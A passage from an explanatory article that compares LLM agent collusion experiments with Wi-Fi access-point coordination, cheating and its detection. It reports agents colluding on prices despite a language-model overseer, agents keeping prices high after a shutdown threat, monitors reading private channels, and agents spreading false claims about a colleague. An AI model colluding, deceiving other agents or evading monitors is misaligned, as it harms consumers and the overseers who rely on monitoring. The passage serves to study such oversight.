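The written ban had little effect. With 90 runs in each condition, the fall from 50% to 44.4% is only five runs, and with GPT-5 Mini the average severity went up. Fines worked much better for every model and pair of models. But the code fined firms for the same kinds of concentration that the researchers used to score the outcome. The researchers acknowledge that firms might learn to stay just below the thresholds and still keep prices high. Like the laws in Rehm's fishery, fines also require someone with the power to enforce them.

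In the auction, the overseer was a language model that rated the sellers' messages every round. If it found clear collusion, the sellers could only send messages of at most five characters from then on. This oversight lowered prices until the researchers added a message from the company's chief executive threatening to shut down agents with poor profit margins. Prices then stayed above $96 with or without the overseer. Those prices do not prove collusion, since each seller may have held out for more on its own.

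The monitor in Nakamura and colleagues' test read the private channel and reported any deal about tasks on the public board. Over 40 problems, the fall in the insiders' advantage is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 6.1 points). The monitor was instructed to report any private agreement over who takes which task, even a harmless one, so it would report two access points that privately agreed to alternate. Because they told every pair in the test to collude, the result doesn't show how many harmless plans the monitor would report.

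Some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. The others stopped believing it once they could see the colleague's true calendar in a shared record, although the false messages continued. Access points could keep a similar record of who transmitted when. This would settle disputes about past airtime, but not whether tonight's traffic is urgent, because only the access point making that claim has that information.

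### Side deals and cheating under fixed rules

A fixed protocol leaves less room for side deals. Under CSMA/CA, access points have no message for proposing one, and Wi-Fi 8's messages cover only the forms of coordination the standard defines. A permitted agreement can still leave an outsider worse off, as it did the third access point in Wilhelmi and colleagues' simulations, but it follows published rules that engineers can study beforehand.

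A single device can still cheat by shortening its random back-off. If it draws from 0 to 3 steps instead of, say, 0 to 15, its average wait falls from 7.5 steps to 1.5. According to *Thwarting Selfish Behavior in 802.11 WLANs* (2013), a user can change this setting with simple commands.

The fixed rule also makes such cheating easier to detect, because everyone knows how an honest device behaves. An honest device would draw a waiting time of 3 or less ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts. In *CWmin Estimation and Collision Identification in Wi-Fi Systems*, Yazdani-Abyaneh and Krunz (2021) had an access point record each device's waiting times and find the setting that best explained them. In simulations, it estimated the setting correctly in 100% of cases with three devices and 96.3% with nine. The access point can then stop serving a device that cheats, but it can't penalise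 a neighbour's access point this way. If neighbours negotiate their schedules in free text, it also has to establish what they agreed before it can tell whether one of them has cheated.

A standard can also favour one side through what its messages leave out. Wilhelmi and Bellalta (2026), in *On the Allocation of Transmit Power for Coordinated Spatial Reuse*, simulated two Wi-Fi 8 access points two metres apart. One served a client three metres away and the other a client one metre away, so the first had the weaker link:

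| Power rule | Weaker link | Stronger link | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 41.8 Mb/s | 70.4 Mb/s | 112.2 Mb/s |
| Both send at full power | 0 | 128.3 Mb/s | 128.3 Mb/s |
| The winner of the channel protects only its own link | 60.6 Mb/s | 125.1 Mb/s | 185.7 Mb/s |
| The winner takes both links into account | 85.0 Mb/s | 127.6 Mb/s | 212.6 Mb/s |

Sending at full power raised the total by 14% and left one access point with nothing. The last rule gave the highest total and the best result for the weaker link, and the stronger link lost almost nothing compared with sending at full power. But the current draft supports only the self-serving rule above the last one, because the draft's messages do not report the quality of the partner's link. Engineers could add a field to report it, although a partner could then understate its link's quality to get better terms.
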